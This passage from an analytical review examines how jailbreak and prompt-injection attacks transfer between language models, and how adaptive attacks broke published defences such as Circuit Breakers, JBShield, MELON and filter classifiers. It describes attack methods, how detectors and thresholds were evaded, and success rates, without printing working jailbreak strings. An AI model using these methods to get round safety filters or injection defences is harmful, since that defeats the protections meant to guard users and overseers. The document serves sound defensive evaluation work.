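Similar internal representations seem to matter more. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for every prompt, which 100 others the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is then

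similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

They also ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests and checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was never poor for very similar models and was sometimes good for dissimilar ones, so high similarity favours transfer but isn't necessary for it.

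Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike. In one of three experiments, they trained Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, which raised the similarity between the two models from 0.28 to 0.42. GCG suffixes made on the retrained Qwen model transferred to Gemma better than suffixes made on the original. The same happened with the other two pairs of models. Gemma's weights never changed, so the earlier, lower transfer rate was partly due to the choice of source model.

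Zou and colleagues had proposed a similar test in 2023. They suggested training copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer improved. Angell and colleagues attacked only open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect on a current closed model is unknown.

Successful suffixes also have something in common inside the model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models. They measured how far each suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction:

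push = refusal component without the suffix − refusal component with it

In all four models, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests other than the ones they were made for. Push also helped to predict which suffixes made on the 1B Llama 3.2 would work on the 3B Qwen2.5, where an increase in push of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. When Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2, the share of request-suffix pairs that succeeded rose by about half at the best setting, from 1.4% to 2.1%.

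### Unreliable transfer between open models

Later work found that suffixes transfer much less reliably than the 2023 rates suggested. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. On average, adding a suffix did not increase harmful replies from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or a version of Starling 7B, all of which had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues reproduced the high success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

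*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a similar difficulty. Of 100 GCG suffixes, each made for a different request, one stood out for working on many other requests. Suffixes that also worked on other models were hard to find.

Transfer failed even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, in both directions. However, suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised its own rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three failed on every request. Their failure on the 7B model therefore mostly reflects a poor search on the 13B model. Meade and colleagues explicitly leave open whether transferable suffixes exist, and claim only that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

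Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the plain Llama 2 7B model on answers from its chat version. The copy refused harmful requests nearly as well as the original, but GCG jailbroke it within a few steps. Attacks built on this copy, or on any of their 20 other source models, almost never transferred to the chat model. A model trained to imitate a target's answers can therefore be much easier to attack than the target, perhaps because it learns to refuse without learning whatever makes the target hard to attack.

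### Transfer from better-aligned to worse-aligned models

Suffixes can transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than Qwen's did on Llama, so transfer was easier from the smaller model to the larger one. They describe the Llama model as better aligned, meaning that it resists harmful requests more.

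Eddoubi and colleagues tested how well attack suffixes transferred among five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the share of 100 requests on which a suffix succeeded when placed either after or before the request.

| Suffix made on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
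| Mistral | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

Attack suffixes developed on Llama 2 succeeded on Vicuna 73% of the time, but none developed on Vicuna succeeded on Llama 2. The two models have the same size, vocabulary and Meta base model. They differ in their later training, and Vicuna's was much weaker on safety.

A plausible reason is that a suffix strong enough to overcome firm refusals is more than strong enough for a model that refuses less firmly. Suppose an attack must lower a refusal score by 2 points on one model and by 6 on another. If suffixes affect both models equally, one made for the second model would work on both, while one that only just worked on the first would fail on the second. Ball and colleagues' results on push fit this explanation, though too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for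 them to test it in that direction.

Vicuna, the usual source, is therefore a poor choice. It is convenient because it is easy to attack, but suffixes found on it are the least likely to be strong enough for a well-defended target. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which studies jailbreaks spread over a simulated conversation, also found that attacks discovered on other open models worked much less well on the largest open model. It recommends using larger open models as sources.

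Transferred suffixes can succeed more often than those found by direct search. GCG succeeded on 12% of requests when it ran directly on the DeepSeek model, but suffixes made on Qwen2.5 succeeded on 27% against the same model. At least 15 of the 100 requests therefore had a working suffix that the direct search missed.

The position of a suffix also matters. When Eddoubi and colleagues put the Llama 2 suffixes only after the request, as in the original search, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna. When they also tried the same strings before the request, it succeeded on 73%. Testing only the standard position would have missed two-thirds of the successes.

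### From Qwen3-4B to larger models

Hofer and colleagues' June 2026 study of prompt injections against agents is the most informative recent test. They took GCG injections made on Qwen3-4B and used them unchanged on seven other models. A single-task injection targets one known situation, while a universal one has to work across many.

| Target | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
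| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

These rates apply only to injections that had already worked on the source model. Hofer and colleagues chose 20 of their 80 test cases this way, so that a failure on the target couldn't just mean the injection had never worked. Across all 80 cases, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B itself only 23% to 24% of the time. An attacker who sent every injection to Qwen3-32B, including those that failed on Qwen3-4B, would probably have a lower success rate than the table shows.

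Within the Qwen family, most of the drop in attack success came with the move away from the source model. Single-task success fell from 61.3% on the 4B model to 24.7% on the 32B model, then barely changed on the 235B model. Universal success fell more steadily. But the 235B model uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 32B model, so comparing those two isn't a clean test of size either.

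The drop was much larger when the attacks moved to a different model family. GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, resisted the injections about as well as GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to transfer is differences in architecture and training, not size alone. They also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. Their own test used a single source model, which they list as a limitation. Optimising on several models at once might have improved transfer.

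Other attacks have carried over to Anthropic's models more often. *ContextualJailbreak* tested 40 attacks developed on one open model against newer versions of Claude. Seven of them drew seriously harmful replies from Opus 4.7, and six did from Sonnet 4.6. These were conversational jailbreaks, not GCG injections, so the results don't contradict Hofer and colleagues' figures, but they show that a near-zero success rate for one kind of transferred attack doesn't imply the same for another.

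### A direct attack on GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues also attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, the black-box rewriting attack. On the full set of 80 cases, transferred GCG injections succeeded on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time, while TAP succeeded 4.5% of the time with single-task injections and 4.7% with universal ones.

The share of cases with at least one success was much higher. Over four independent searches, universal TAP broke 30% of the cases and single-task TAP about 14%. Hofer and colleagues ran each search's injection six times, so the 30% reflects up to 24 tries per case. Still, GPT-5 had a working injection in at least 24 of the 80 cases, which the transfer results did not reveal.

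GPT-5 does seem harder to attack than Qwen3-4B. Universal TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, nearly ten times its rate on GPT-5. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B and under 1% when transferred to GPT-5, a gap of at least 24-fold. The two ratios differ partly because they come from different kinds of attack, but a transfer test alone would have exaggerated GPT-5's advantage.

Different kinds of injection worked on the two models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections disguised as urgent orders from an administrator. GPT-5 usually ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. It was more likely to follow an injection that looked like an expected part of a document, or that presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. An attacker searching for injections that work on Qwen3-4B has no reason to look for these subtler ones, because cruder ones already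 succeed.

Whether an attack transfers can also depend on the software around the model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. It tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5. With a memory system that searches stored text, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With Mem0, another memory system, it fell from 85% to 0%. Both tests used the same two models, so the models alone can't explain the difference between the two drops. The paper attributes the larger drop to Mem0 needing more precisely formatted injections. It predicts that tuning them on GPT-5 would raise success, but did not test this because of the cost.

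For jailbreaks, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that seven earlier attacks all scored 0% on GPT-5, while a new transfer attack scored 18.67%. On the older GPT-4.1, one of those seven had come within four percentage points of the new attack. The failure of several attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbreakable if they all fail for similar reasons. In many of the new attack's failures on closed models, the model had started to give a harmful answer before a separate filter intercepted it. The filter protects the public but doesn't make the model itself more robust.

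### Separating size from distance

A suffix can fail to transfer between models of similar size, and it can still work on a model larger than the one it was made on. Eddoubi and colleagues tested models of about the same size and found transfer rates between them ranging from 0% to 73%. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes made only on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models.

In a typical test, the large closed target differs from the small open model used to develop the attack in size, training data, safety training, tokeniser and surrounding filters. Any of these differences could explain a low transfer rate. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not publish the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude.

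A better test would use several sizes of one model family and make suffixes on each. If suffixes from every source succeeded least often on the largest model, that would suggest that the largest model is harder to break. If each model instead resisted mainly suffixes from sources far from it in size, the low success rates would reflect the size difference between source and target. The tester would also need to search directly on every model to measure how often it breaks under an attack made for it.

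### A transferred attack as a starting point

If a transferred suffix fails, an attacker can still change the rest of the prompt. A member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded with the transferred suffixes. The suffixes alone hardly ever worked on Claude 2, but playing a short word game before the request produced some harmful answers.

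*Climbing the Hill* (2026) does this automatically, with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning on a series of targets. The attacker model carries over from one target to the next and writes new injections rather than reusing a fixed string. When first tested on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, it succeeded within ten attempts on 6.1% of cases, which is the figure a transfer test alone would have recorded. After further training against Terra, it succeeded on 45.0%.

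This head start matters because reinforcement learning needs some early successes to learn from, and RL-Hammer mostly lacked them against HoS. Transferred attacks can supply the first few even when they succeed too rarely to worry a developer.

With no further training, the same attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 7.3% of cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust and a considerably more expensive model in the family, and on 16.7% of tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub. The overall rate is slightly above the attacker's starting rate on Terra, so training against Sol might raise it substantially. The experimenters lacked the budget to try this, and Sol may be harder to learn from. For now, 7.3% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker trained against Sol could achieve.

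### Blocked strings

A published suffix may stop working because the developer has seen it. Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so they expected their printed examples to stop working. A developer can add a known string to an input filter or train the model to refuse requests that contain it, but this may not help against other suffixes. Liao and Sun found thousands of working suffixes per request on Llama 2 7B, and blocking a few would leave almost all of them unblocked.

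Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on closed models because they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had patched the models against such suffixes, or what filters and hidden instructions surrounded them. Open models avoid part of this problem because a downloaded copy stays the same after a suffix becomes public.

Blocking can also create a false trend with size. If the larger models in a comparison are newer, they may resist a well-known suffix only because their developers have had more time to collect published attacks and train against them. Making new suffixes on the same source after every model has been released removes this advantage. If the old string fails and the new ones work, the model has learned to resist that string but not the attack that produced it. *TAO-Attack*'s 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo came from a newly made Vicuna suffix, which suggests that any blocking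 of the 2023 strings had not removed that model's weakness to suffixes from Vicuna.

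## Evaluations that do not adapt to the model or defence

Attacks that nobody designed for their target include a suffix carried over from another model, a static set of old jailbreaks, and GCG run on a new model with settings that its inventors chose for older ones.

### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defender has fully specified the defence, and uses knowledge of that defence within the limits of the threat model. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker has to adapt again. The idea extends to a model with no added defence, where the attacker can use knowledge of how its developers trained it and how it responds.

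An attack can be strong, white-box or lengthy without being adaptive. For example, GCG uses the model's gradients and a long search, but it succeeded on only 6% of requests against R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to resist it. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion first attacked R2D2 with a hand-written prompt template and a suffix found by random search. This method had broken Llama 2, but it succeeded on 12% of requests against R2D2.

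They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix. A template with a different structure, built around an example for the model to imitate, succeeded on 90% of requests without search and 100% with random search. The 6% for GCG was measured on different requests with a different judge, but the other three figures are directly comparable. The new template was less effective on Llama 2, as expected of an attack fitted to one target.

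Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the best attack on it, since different attacks may succeed on different inputs. If one attack succeeds on half the inputs and a second succeeds on the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every input.

### From cryptography to language models

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, where they let a defender keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. They add that running the best existing attacks with default settings is not enough to test a new defence, because researchers have tuned those settings only on existing defences.

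Researchers working on image classifiers soon accepted in principle that defences should be tested with attacks adapted to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

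A common fault was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other evaluations used a loss that did not closely track attack success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Sometimes a black-box attack worked better than a gradient-based one.

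No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion now looks too strong, because an AI agent designed the V38 attack, which raised the attack success rate against Heads of Security from 2% to 90%.

### Twelve published defences

By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues thought that evaluation had become worse for language models than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Researchers were testing new defences on static attack sets, or on generic attacks with small budgets. The team re-tested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, with four kinds of attacker:

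- **Gradient.** This was ordinary GCG, which the team used against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model proposes an input, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then updates the attacker's weights. The model also received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites promising inputs from a pool, and another model scores the results. Each case had a limit of 800 queries.
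- **Human.** More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work. The table gives the automated results. In these tests, the four filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | over 95% |
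| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Trains the model on prompt injections | Search | 96% |
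| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 76%, then 95% |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether text distracts a second model from repeating a secret key. The attacker tried to make the main model do a different task from the one it had been given, such as sorting spam instead of judging sentiment. The trained attacker evaded the check every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

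The table shows that the original scores were weak evidence of robustness. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, which only change the prompt. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the benchmarks and goals differ.

The PIGuard filter resisted attacks best, but an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much text of every kind.

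The attacks on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, a static attack succeeded against it 23% of the time. The search, which used feedback from the live system, reached 76% with no information about the defence. It reached 95% once it was given the design and could write injections that behaved differently in the two runs. An evaluation that uses feedback but not the design can therefore be much stronger than a static one and still underestimate how often an informed attacker would succeed.

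### Static scores and the underlying model

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on four models with and without these defences, using 80 cases from AgentDojo.

| Model | Static attack, no defence | Search, no defence | Search, Spotlighting | Search, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 99% | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 99% | 64% |
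| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 75% | 47% | 49% |

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the two models are the same size. The gap between them is 30 percentage points under the static attack, which makes the fine-tuning look very effective, but 4 points under search. The 96% is further evidence that V38 missed working injections on this model.

The search still succeeded less often on GPT-5-mini than on the other models, and its successes took a median of 58 queries, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5-mini too, but they didn't test this. They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The results for three of the models fit that conclusion well, but Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5-mini from 75% to 47%. Chance in the choice of cases probably doesn't explain this drop, though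 chance in the search might, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

GPT-5-mini's static score of 0% is the more important number for comparing models. Any model that has learned to resist one well-known template will score 0%, even if it resists nothing else.

### Human attackers on the same cases

The competition and the search overlapped on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%.

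The comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each combination and the search had a single run with no restarts. Together, the human attackers clearly did better than this search, but a typical individual did not. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The participants didn't know that a defence might be present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and adjust their next attempt. Their success rates therefore reflect adaptation to the system's behaviour. In a strict adaptive evaluation, they would also have known how the system was designed.

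### Re-tests of single defences

Circuit Breakers had failed a re-test long before Nasr and colleagues' attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the defence, had tested it against several white-box attacks, including one that adjusted the input embeddings directly. The defence seemed to hold even though this attack requires more access than most real attackers have. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on a protected Mistral 7B and 9.6% on a protected Llama 3 8B.

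*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) made three changes to that attack. It replaced the optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size. It also started the search from a readable instruction, because the original row of "x" characters made the model go on writing "x" after the target phrase. These two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% and 51.7% on the two models. Finally, it generated 20 replies over the course of each attack and counted a success if any was harmful, which raised the rate to 100% on both models.

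The last step partly reflects a more generous way of counting, but the first two gave the attacker no extra attempts. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning, so the original scores had depended on fairly basic faults in the attack. They accept that embedding attacks are unrealistic against closed models. Nasr and colleagues later also reached 100% using only text, so that objection does not apply to their attack.

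JBShield had even reported an adaptive evaluation, with a success rate of 0% in some settings. It reads a model's internal activations and flags a prompt only if two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, both pass their thresholds. In their 2026 re-test on Llama 3 8B, Derya and Sunar built their attack in stages:

| What the modified GCG tries to lower | Best success against the detector |
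|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 6.1% |
| JBShield's scores | 50.0% |
| The tendency to refuse and the harmful-content score | 53.4% |

The final attack left the jailbreak score high and lowered only the other score, which was enough because JBShield blocks a prompt only when both are high. Against a second part of JBShield, which alters the model's activations instead of blocking the prompt, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time in the same setting. These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no suffix. Counting all 100 requests, the rates are 47% and 27%. A researcher who had stopped at the attack in the first row would have reported that JBShield was robust, so the fact that a paper includes an adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

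Derya and Sunar then proposed a new defence, which checks activations at three layers and five token positions. It detected every prompt from their attack on JBShield. When they adapted the attack to the new defence, it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. A real gain in robustness should produce a result like this, but this one comes from the defence's designers, on one 8B model, with attacks limited to GCG-style suffixes. The new defence detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request.

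*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection and broke each more than half the time. One was a trained detector that flagged 61% of the original attacks on both test agents. The detector flagged 1% of attacks on one agent and 10% on the other after the attackers included it in GCG's objective.

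Zhan and colleagues note that their attacks did better against the defended agents than the original attacks did against undefended ones. This doesn't show that the defences were useless, because the original attacks were not optimised. A fair comparison would also run GCG against the undefended agents.

### Settings tuned on small models

These re-tests suggest an explanation for the fall in attack success with size:

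1. An attack's success depends on its settings, such as the prompt template, the target opening, the suffix length and the number of candidates.
2. Researchers mostly choose those settings by trial on models of about 7 billion parameters, which are cheap to run.
3. The best settings for a small model are often not the best for a larger one.
4. So an attack that uses the same settings at every size is adaptive for the small models only, and some of its failures on larger models come from the settings.

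Suppose a researcher tunes an attack separately on a 7B and a 70B model, then tests each version on both models.

| Settings | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the 7B model | 80% | 35% |
| Tuned on the 70B model | 50% | 75% |

A study that used only the first row would report a fall of 45 percentage points, but the fall is 5 points when the attack uses the best settings for each model.

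Tests on two OpenAI models, both now old, gave a very similar result. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed their standard template by trial and error on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it succeeded on 100% of requests. On GPT-4o it succeeded on none, and adding random search barely helped. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests, and on 100% with random search. Testing GPT-4o with only the first template would have made it look almost unbreakable. GPT-4o is newer and more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it may not be larger, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

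The best evidence on size comes from the same paper's attacks on Llama 2. The standard template alone failed on every request at every size. The researchers then used random search to find a suffix that worked on an easy request, and started the searches for harder requests from that suffix. Suffixes found on one size worked to some extent on another, but repeating the whole procedure for each size worked best.

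| Attack on Llama 2 | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, from earlier studies | 54% | 30% | 38% |
| Standard template alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template and search, repeated for each size | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GCG scores for the two larger models come from HarmBench, which used different requests and a different judge from the 7B score, so the first row is weak evidence of a trend. The last row uses the same 50 requests and the same judge for every model. It shows that working inputs existed for these requests on the larger models, despite their low GCG scores. But a rate of 100% doesn't show whether the 70B model took more work to break.

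An adaptive attack can stop being adaptive when others reuse it. *SoK* (2026), a survey that runs many jailbreaks in one benchmark, includes a method labelled "LLM-Adaptive", which is apparently the same attack. It averaged 57.65%, and two other attacks scored higher. The targets differ from those in the original study, so the lower figure can't be attributed only to a lack of adaptation.

### Objections to the argument from tuning

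An attacker can read about a defence's specific mechanism and work around it, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield's two thresholds. Size is different, because a larger model might resist attacks by understanding requests better, and then there may be no single component to target. The long record of broken defences therefore gives little reason to expect that better-adapted attacks would cancel out the effect of size.

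The effect of a defence can also differ greatly between models of almost the same size. Niloy and Rahaman found that paraphrasing each prompt before passing it to the model cut attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral 7B, attack success was 60% with the defence and 50% without it. These scores are provisional and come from a rule-based judge. The study's phrase-matching judge had miscounted many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, so the fall in attack success on that model may be smaller than it looks.

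This objection limits what we can conclude from the re-tests, but the problem with default settings remains. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini had no added defence in the tests described above, and an attack that adapted to the model succeeded far more often against both than a fixed one did.

Most of the re-tests also didn't vary model size. Schwinn and Geisler, Derya and Sunar, and Zhan and colleagues all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues included larger and smaller models from the same families, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but their competition showed no consistent effect of size. With reasoning on and no defence, 11.1% of attempts succeeded on Pro and 5.0% on Flash in one task, while in another the rates were 5.1% and 12.8%. These attacks were written by hand, so they don't test whether an automated attack's settings carry over between sizes. The only direct test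 of the argument here is therefore on Llama 2, a single family from 2023.

Attack settings do sometimes carry over to larger models. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) used one configuration on 40 open models from 0.5B to 32B and broke most of them in fewer than 30 rounds, including those with 30 or 32 billion parameters. The Claudini methods, which an agent developed on 7B models, later succeeded in all 50 test cases on Meta-SecAlign-70B. Premise 3 is therefore false for some attacks, at least up to these sizes. It may still hold for GCG with its usual target and budget, which produced many of the reported trends.

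Adaptive testing can also bias a comparison in the other direction. A tester who stops as soon as an attack works will spend much longer on a strong model than on a weak one, so the final scores may be equal even though one model was much harder to break. To compare sizes fairly, a tester would tune the attack for each model with the same number of trials, using requests kept separate from the final test, and then run every tuned version of the attack on every model. If the larger model still did better against the attack tuned for it, poor attack settings would no longer be a good explanation.

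## Attackers whose ability keeps pace with the target

An attack can suit its target and still fail because the attacker isn't capable enough. This is a particular risk when one language model writes the prompts meant to break another. If the attacking model stays the same while the targets become more capable, its success rate may fall even though a better attacker would succeed as often as before. The fourth premise, that the test attacker was as capable as the attackers the model will face, would then be false.

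### Attack success and the capability gap

A year before *Claudini*, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied the ability of both attackers and targets. The researchers tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 attacking models and 29 targets. Safety-trained models usually refuse to take part in an attack, so the researchers first removed the attackers' refusals by fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmful examples.

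The attackers followed four published recipes:

- PAIR rewrites a request over five rounds, using the target's replies and a judge's scores, and does this five times from scratch.
- TAP also rewrites the request in rounds, but writes several versions each time and continues from the best two.
- PAP tries 25 persuasion strategies from a list of 40, with no feedback from the target.
- Crescendo leads up to the request over a conversation of several turns.

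Each recipe allowed 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and a single harmful answer counted as a success. The score for each pair came from whichever recipe worked best.

To measure ability, the team used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from mathematics to law. They defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

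The best attacker scored 62% on MMLU-Pro, which is 0.49 on the logit scale. A target scoring 82% would be at 1.52, so the gap would be −1.03, in the target's favour.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the gap to the log-odds of success. The median line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Converted back to percentages, this gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

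| Who is ahead | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Target, by one unit | −1 | 7% |
| Neither | 0 | 31% |
| Attacker, by one unit | +1 | 72% |

The formula can be applied to three sizes of Qwen2.5, first with the same 7B attacker for all three and then with an attacker made from each target.

| Target | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success, 7B attacker | Predicted success, attacker made from the target |
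|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 54% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63% | 12% | 30% |

With the fixed attacker, predicted success falls by 42 percentage points between the smallest and largest targets. With a matched attacker it falls by only 8, partly because the 3B model happened to score higher on MMLU-Pro after its refusals were removed. These figures are calculated from the median line, not measured, but they show how success could fall steeply with target size when the attacker is fixed, yet barely fall when the attacker grows too.

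The larger model still has an advantage under this formula. Against any given attacker, each unit of extra ability in the target divides the odds of success by about 5.6. But the success rate depends on the attacker's ability as well as the target's, so a model's robustness can decline after release without any change to its weights. For example, if a deployed model scores 75% and the best available attacker improves from 62% to 80%, the predicted success rate rises from 14% to 43%.

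The formula is also about capability, which is not the same as size. Qwen2.5 7B scored 45% on MMLU-Pro, while the older Llama 2 70B scored 33%.

### A forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them. They represent a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Their median line then gives these success rates:

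| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted human success |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

Predicted success falls about fifteenfold between benchmark scores of 95% and 99%, a range where a few faulty questions could affect the score as much as real ability does. The prediction at 99% is also an extrapolation. With 50 requests per pair, the fit treated a success rate of zero as 1%, so the data can't show what happens below 1%.

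The forecast depends heavily on how one measures the gap. Panfilov and colleagues also tried the log of the ratio of the two scores, which fitted the data slightly better on average (R² of 0.66 compared with 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit). On that scale, even a perfect target would lead the human by only ln(1/0.898), or 0.11. If the line had the same intercept and three times the slope, predicted human success would fall from 31% to 21% and no further. They prefer the logit scale because they expect it to work better for models near the top of the benchmark, but they had few such models to test this on.

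A multiple-choice score is also an odd measure of how well a person can attack a model. Few people would score 89.8% across so many subjects, and someone who did might be poor at jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn from one attack to the next, which the four recipes don't allow.

Expert attackers were still succeeding in 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a team at AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing on the next generation, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules.

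OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on one A100 graphics processor. With the best jailbreak it found, the model initially completed 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks, and 0% after OpenAI added defences against that jailbreak. The 0% result is weak evidence about other jailbreaks, and AISI expects further testing to find more.

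These results don't refute the forecast, which concerns a human attacker of fixed ability who makes about 25 attempts. AISI's experts work for hours and have software that can send a target thousands of prompts, so their ability grows as their tools improve. But real attackers can use tools too, so the forecast is a poor guide to how safe future models will be.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

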